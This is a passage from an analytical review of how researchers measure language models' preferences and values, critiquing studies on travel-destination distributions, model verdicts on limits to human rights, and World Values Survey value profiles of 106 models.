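| 300 single choices | 1.0 | 2 | 0.18 bits |
| 20 verbalised distributions | 0.2 | 35 | 3.97 bits |
| 18 verbalised distributions | 1.0 | 34 | 4.25 bits |

At temperature 0.2, all 300 single choices were Chicago O'Hare. At temperature 1, 97% were O'Hare and 3% were Midway, which is also in Chicago. Huang and colleagues conclude that repeated single choices do not capture the structure of the distribution.

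The single choices may instead accurately reflect a very concentrated distribution. At temperature 1, without truncation, the share of replies naming O'Hare estimates the probability that the model names it when asked for one destination. With 300 draws, the 97% estimate is precise, and any airport that never appeared probably has a probability below about 1%. Asking again at temperature 0.2 adds almost no information, because that setting raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling. If each airport were a single token, the chance of getting Midway would fall from 3% to about three in a hundred million.

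The two prompts also call for different kinds of answer. A travel agent might name the same city every time when asked for one likely destination, but give a long list when asked what share of travellers goes to each city, and both answers could be right. Huang and colleagues come close to this reading when they describe the single choice as the model's "point estimate" and the written probabilities as its beliefs. If so, the single choices failed only as a way to obtain the written distribution.

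The single choices are the relevant result for someone building a booking assistant that recommends one destination, and they show that almost every user would get the same suggestion. They are almost certainly a bad description of air travel for someone simulating it, since it is hard to believe that 97% of passengers leaving Indianapolis fly to O'Hare. Huang and colleagues did not compare either result with real journeys, so the verbalised distribution can be just as wrong, even though it includes 35 destinations.

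The researchers asked three Llama models for probability distributions over destinations for 20 traveller personas. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models gave the highest probability to the same destination for only 30% of the personas, and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models did so for 5%. When two models disagree about the most popular destination, at least one of them is wrong about real travellers, so these disagreements are a reason to doubt the distributions.

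Huang and colleagues defend the method by saying they were testing whether distributions are reproducible, not whether they are accurate. Their evidence for reproducibility is better. The most probable destinations settled after a few calls, and most of the variation between calls was among unlikely destinations. Greedy decoding also kept most of the spread, giving 27 destinations from Indianapolis compared with 32 at temperature 0.2. It can do so because the spread in a verbalised distribution is in the written numbers. In the petrol example, a model that writes "55% support" under greedy decoding still shows a divided public, while one that picks an option makes the public look unanimous.

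A reproducible distribution could reflect a stable preference, a stable belief about travellers, or a habit of listing large airports. Researchers in an earlier comparison of readouts for predicting shoppers' behaviour could check stated probabilities against purchases. Without such a check, repeating the question shows only that the model gives similar numbers each time.

### Ratings and written opinions

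In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by holding people without charge during a security threat. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and asked models for their own verdicts on whether each action was acceptable.

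In the rating version, the model had to reply with a number from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). For six of the eleven models in the comparison with people, the researchers could read the probabilities of the five digits. For the other five, which didn't provide probabilities, the researchers sampled ten replies at temperature 1. In the open-ended version, each model wrote a paragraph five times at temperature 0.6, and GPT-4.1 rated the paragraphs on the same scale.

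Four graduate students also rated 20 of the English scenarios. The table shows how far each selected model's average score was above or below the students' average of 2.86.

| Model | Rating scale | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.85 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +0.14 | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.14 | +0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14 | −0.60 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | +0.39 | +0.28 |
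| GPT-4o | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Average of all 11 models | +0.22 | +0.29 |

None of the eleven models differed significantly from the students on the rating scale, but nine did in their open-ended replies. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that models can look well aligned with people in a constrained test but diverge from them in more natural use.

The count of significant results exaggerates the change. The average difference from the students barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.29. Mistral Medium 3 was closer to the students in its open-ended replies than on the rating scale, yet only the open-ended difference was significant. The tests must therefore have differed in precision, possibly because they used different numbers of ratings. The reported averages are consistent with 20 whole-number ratings per model on the scale, one for each scenario, and 100 in the open-ended version, five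 for each scenario. If all 100 were treated as independent observations, which is the mistake Miller warns against, the open-ended results overstate the evidence.

Some models changed much more than that average. Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had identical scores on the rating scale, but in open-ended replies Mistral Large 2 was more than a point more accepting of the restrictions than Claude Sonnet 4. Someone choosing between those two for a product that discusses public policy would miss this difference if they looked only at the ratings.

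The study can't show what caused these changes, because the two versions differ in the task, the sampling and the grading. Writing an explanation may lead a model to a different verdict, or the grader may give a cautious paragraph a different rating than the model would have given the action. Samway and colleagues compared the grader with two people on 100 replies. It matched one person's ratings 80% of the time and the other's 62%, and nearly all the disagreements were by one point. Errors of that size could explain a shift of 0.2, but probably not one of 0.6 or 0.7 unless nearly all the errors were in the same direction. The two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time, so some replies may not have expressed a clear position.

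The open-ended replies are better evidence of what users will read, and Samway and colleagues use them for the rest of their analysis. It is much less certain that they reveal a stable preference. In English, the average score rose by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4, when the instruction changed from defending individual rights to defending government authority. When told to defend government authority, Gemma 3 27B endorsed nearly everything, while Claude Sonnet 4's score stayed at 2.4. Gemma may have been playing the role it was given, so these results don't prove that it lacks a preference. But a researcher who wants to attribute a view to Gemma would have to explain why its reply without such an instruction deserves more weight.

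GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores also varied with the language of the question, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on translations of the same scenarios. Some of that gap may come from the researchers translating the replies back into English before grading them.

### A value profile for 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about stable preferences. It defines a model's values as a latent and stable structure of preferences that shows up across many contexts. The researchers gave 23 closed and 83 open models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They asked each question in 625 settings that varied economic conditions, social norms, risk and hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores for ten values, such as power, tradition and security, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom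 Schwartz.

The conversion starts from the probabilities of the possible responses:

v = Σ_q w_q ⊙ Σ_a P(a | q) φ(a)

P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and φ(a) turns that answer into a score for each of the ten values. The weights w_q are +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the question counts for a value, against it or not at all. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each score by its weight. The sum over all questions is the model's profile v.

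Zhang and colleagues compared these profiles with those of about 95,000 people. They report that leading models cluster tightly near the edge of the human range. The closest human type makes up only 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. On average, the closed models were 87% further from the human average than people typically were, and the open models were 43% further. The researchers conclude that models have values of their own and can't stand in for human populations.

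The formula may account for some of the tight clustering, because it averages out the variation among a model's possible answers, while each person in the survey gave one answer to each question. In the petrol example, 100 people split 55 to 45 differ from each other, but 100 calculations from the model's probabilities all give exactly 0.55. The averaging doesn't explain why the models' averages are so far from people's averages, and Zhang and colleagues attribute about 92% of the overall gap to that difference.

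Averaging also hides how a model divides its answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time gets the same average score as one that always answers 3, the middle position. The first model would give users opposite opinions in different conversations.

A more basic problem is that a response bias can be as stable as a preference. A model that favours the number 2 on every scale would do so in all 625 settings and get a consistent profile. Zhang and colleagues asked each question separately, which prevents earlier questions from influencing later ones but doesn't remove a bias toward particular numbers. Reversing the scales would help tell the two apart, because a model with a real preference would switch to the other end of the scale, while a model with a number bias would keep choosing the same number. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results show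 why this test matters.

Zhang and colleagues also argue for a stable core, citing experiments in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly gave the same wrong answers. But the models were predicting which emoji belonged with a tweet. That task has correct answers, so persistent errors on it are evidence of a persistent misjudgment, not of a value.

Their other results show that scores can change considerably. Prompts about social norms significantly changed scores for eight of the ten values, and writing out reasoning before answering shifted the scores too. In two smaller models, changing the prompt alone moved most of the ten values past the researchers' threshold for an effective intervention. The researchers explain this by separating a model's underlying tendency from the values it expresses, which also depend on the context and the reasoning. That distinction is sensible, but it makes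 the underlying tendency harder to test, because researchers can count stable answers as evidence for it and attribute changed answers to the context.

A better test would be whether a profile predicts something the researchers did not use to build it, such as the model's choices in a realistic task. According to Samway and colleagues' summary, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind, measuring models' values from token probabilities, the perplexity of whole sequences and open-ended text. Changes to the input affected all three measures, and the values correlated only weakly with what the models did in situations where those values were relevant.
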